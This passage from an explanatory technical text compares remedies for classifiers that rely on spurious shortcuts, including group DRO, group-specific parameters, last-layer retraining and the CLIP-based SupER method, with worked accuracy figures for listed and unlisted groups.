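For a model's feature, this means interpreting the same response differently in each group. When the shortcut fires on a common input, it raises the log odds of a positive label by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. On a rare input it lowers them by 0.85, because the shortcut fires more often on negatives than on positives in that group. The sound feature shifts the log odds by 1.73 in both groups, so the model follows the shortcut on common inputs and the sound feature on rare ones. Accuracy is 85% on rare inputs and 94.8% overall, with no loss from the 95% accuracy on common inputs.

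The drawback is that the model needs the group label of each new input, whereas group DRO needs group labels only during training. If a program recognized only half of the rare inputs, accuracy on the rare group would fall from 85% to 57.5%. The rare group's separate parameters also have to be estimated from its own data. With 16 labeled rare inputs, the estimate of the shortcut's 30% accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 points.

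### Groups left off the list

Every remedy so far uses a list of groups or a sample of rare inputs, and either may be incomplete. Suppose the data contain two more small groups that nobody has listed. In group U the shortcut fails as it does on the rare inputs, with 30% accuracy. In group V the shortcut is right on 95% of inputs, but the sound feature is right on only 40%.

| Remedy | Common | Listed rare group | Unlisted group U | Unlisted group V |
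|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shortcut unchanged | 95% | 30% | 30% | 95% |
| Drop it, or use group DRO | 85% | 85% | 85% | 40% |
| Let its parameters differ by group | 95% | 85% | 30% | 95% |

Partial invariance doesn't change how the model performs on either unlisted group, because the model treats their members as common inputs. Dropping the shortcut helps group U, even if no one knows the group exists, but harms group V. The safer remedy therefore depends on whether the unlisted failures have the same cause as the listed one.

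Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related result about group DRO. For any division of the data into at least two groups, there is a group whose omission means that either ordinary training already achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss on the remaining groups, or some model that achieves that loss does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The result does not imply that omitting a group always harms it.

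Their experiments are more encouraging. On CivilComments, they revealed only one identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim, and measured the worst accuracy across all identities. Group DRO scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. But retraining the last layer with toxic and nontoxic comments balanced, without using group labels in training, scored between 61.5% and 63.1%. Much of group DRO's gain may therefore come from balancing the toxicity labels rather than from knowing one of the groups.

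A group with no training examples is a harder case. Liu and colleagues trained models on a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land and no land birds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 46.4% for ordinary training, 56.5% for group DRO and 48.2% for DFR. The training data alone don't determine whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds, since both give the same labels.

Their own method, SupER, supplies the missing information by naming the general category, "bird". It uses the image and text model CLIP to find the parts of each picture that match this word, and trains the classifier to rely on those parts. Content experts can similarly object to an exam question before anyone from the affected group has taken the test, because they know what the question should measure. SupER's worst-group accuracy was 79.7%. On the usual version of Waterbirds, which has some examples of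 every group, it was 84.4%, slightly below the 87.2% that Liu and colleagues report for group DRO.
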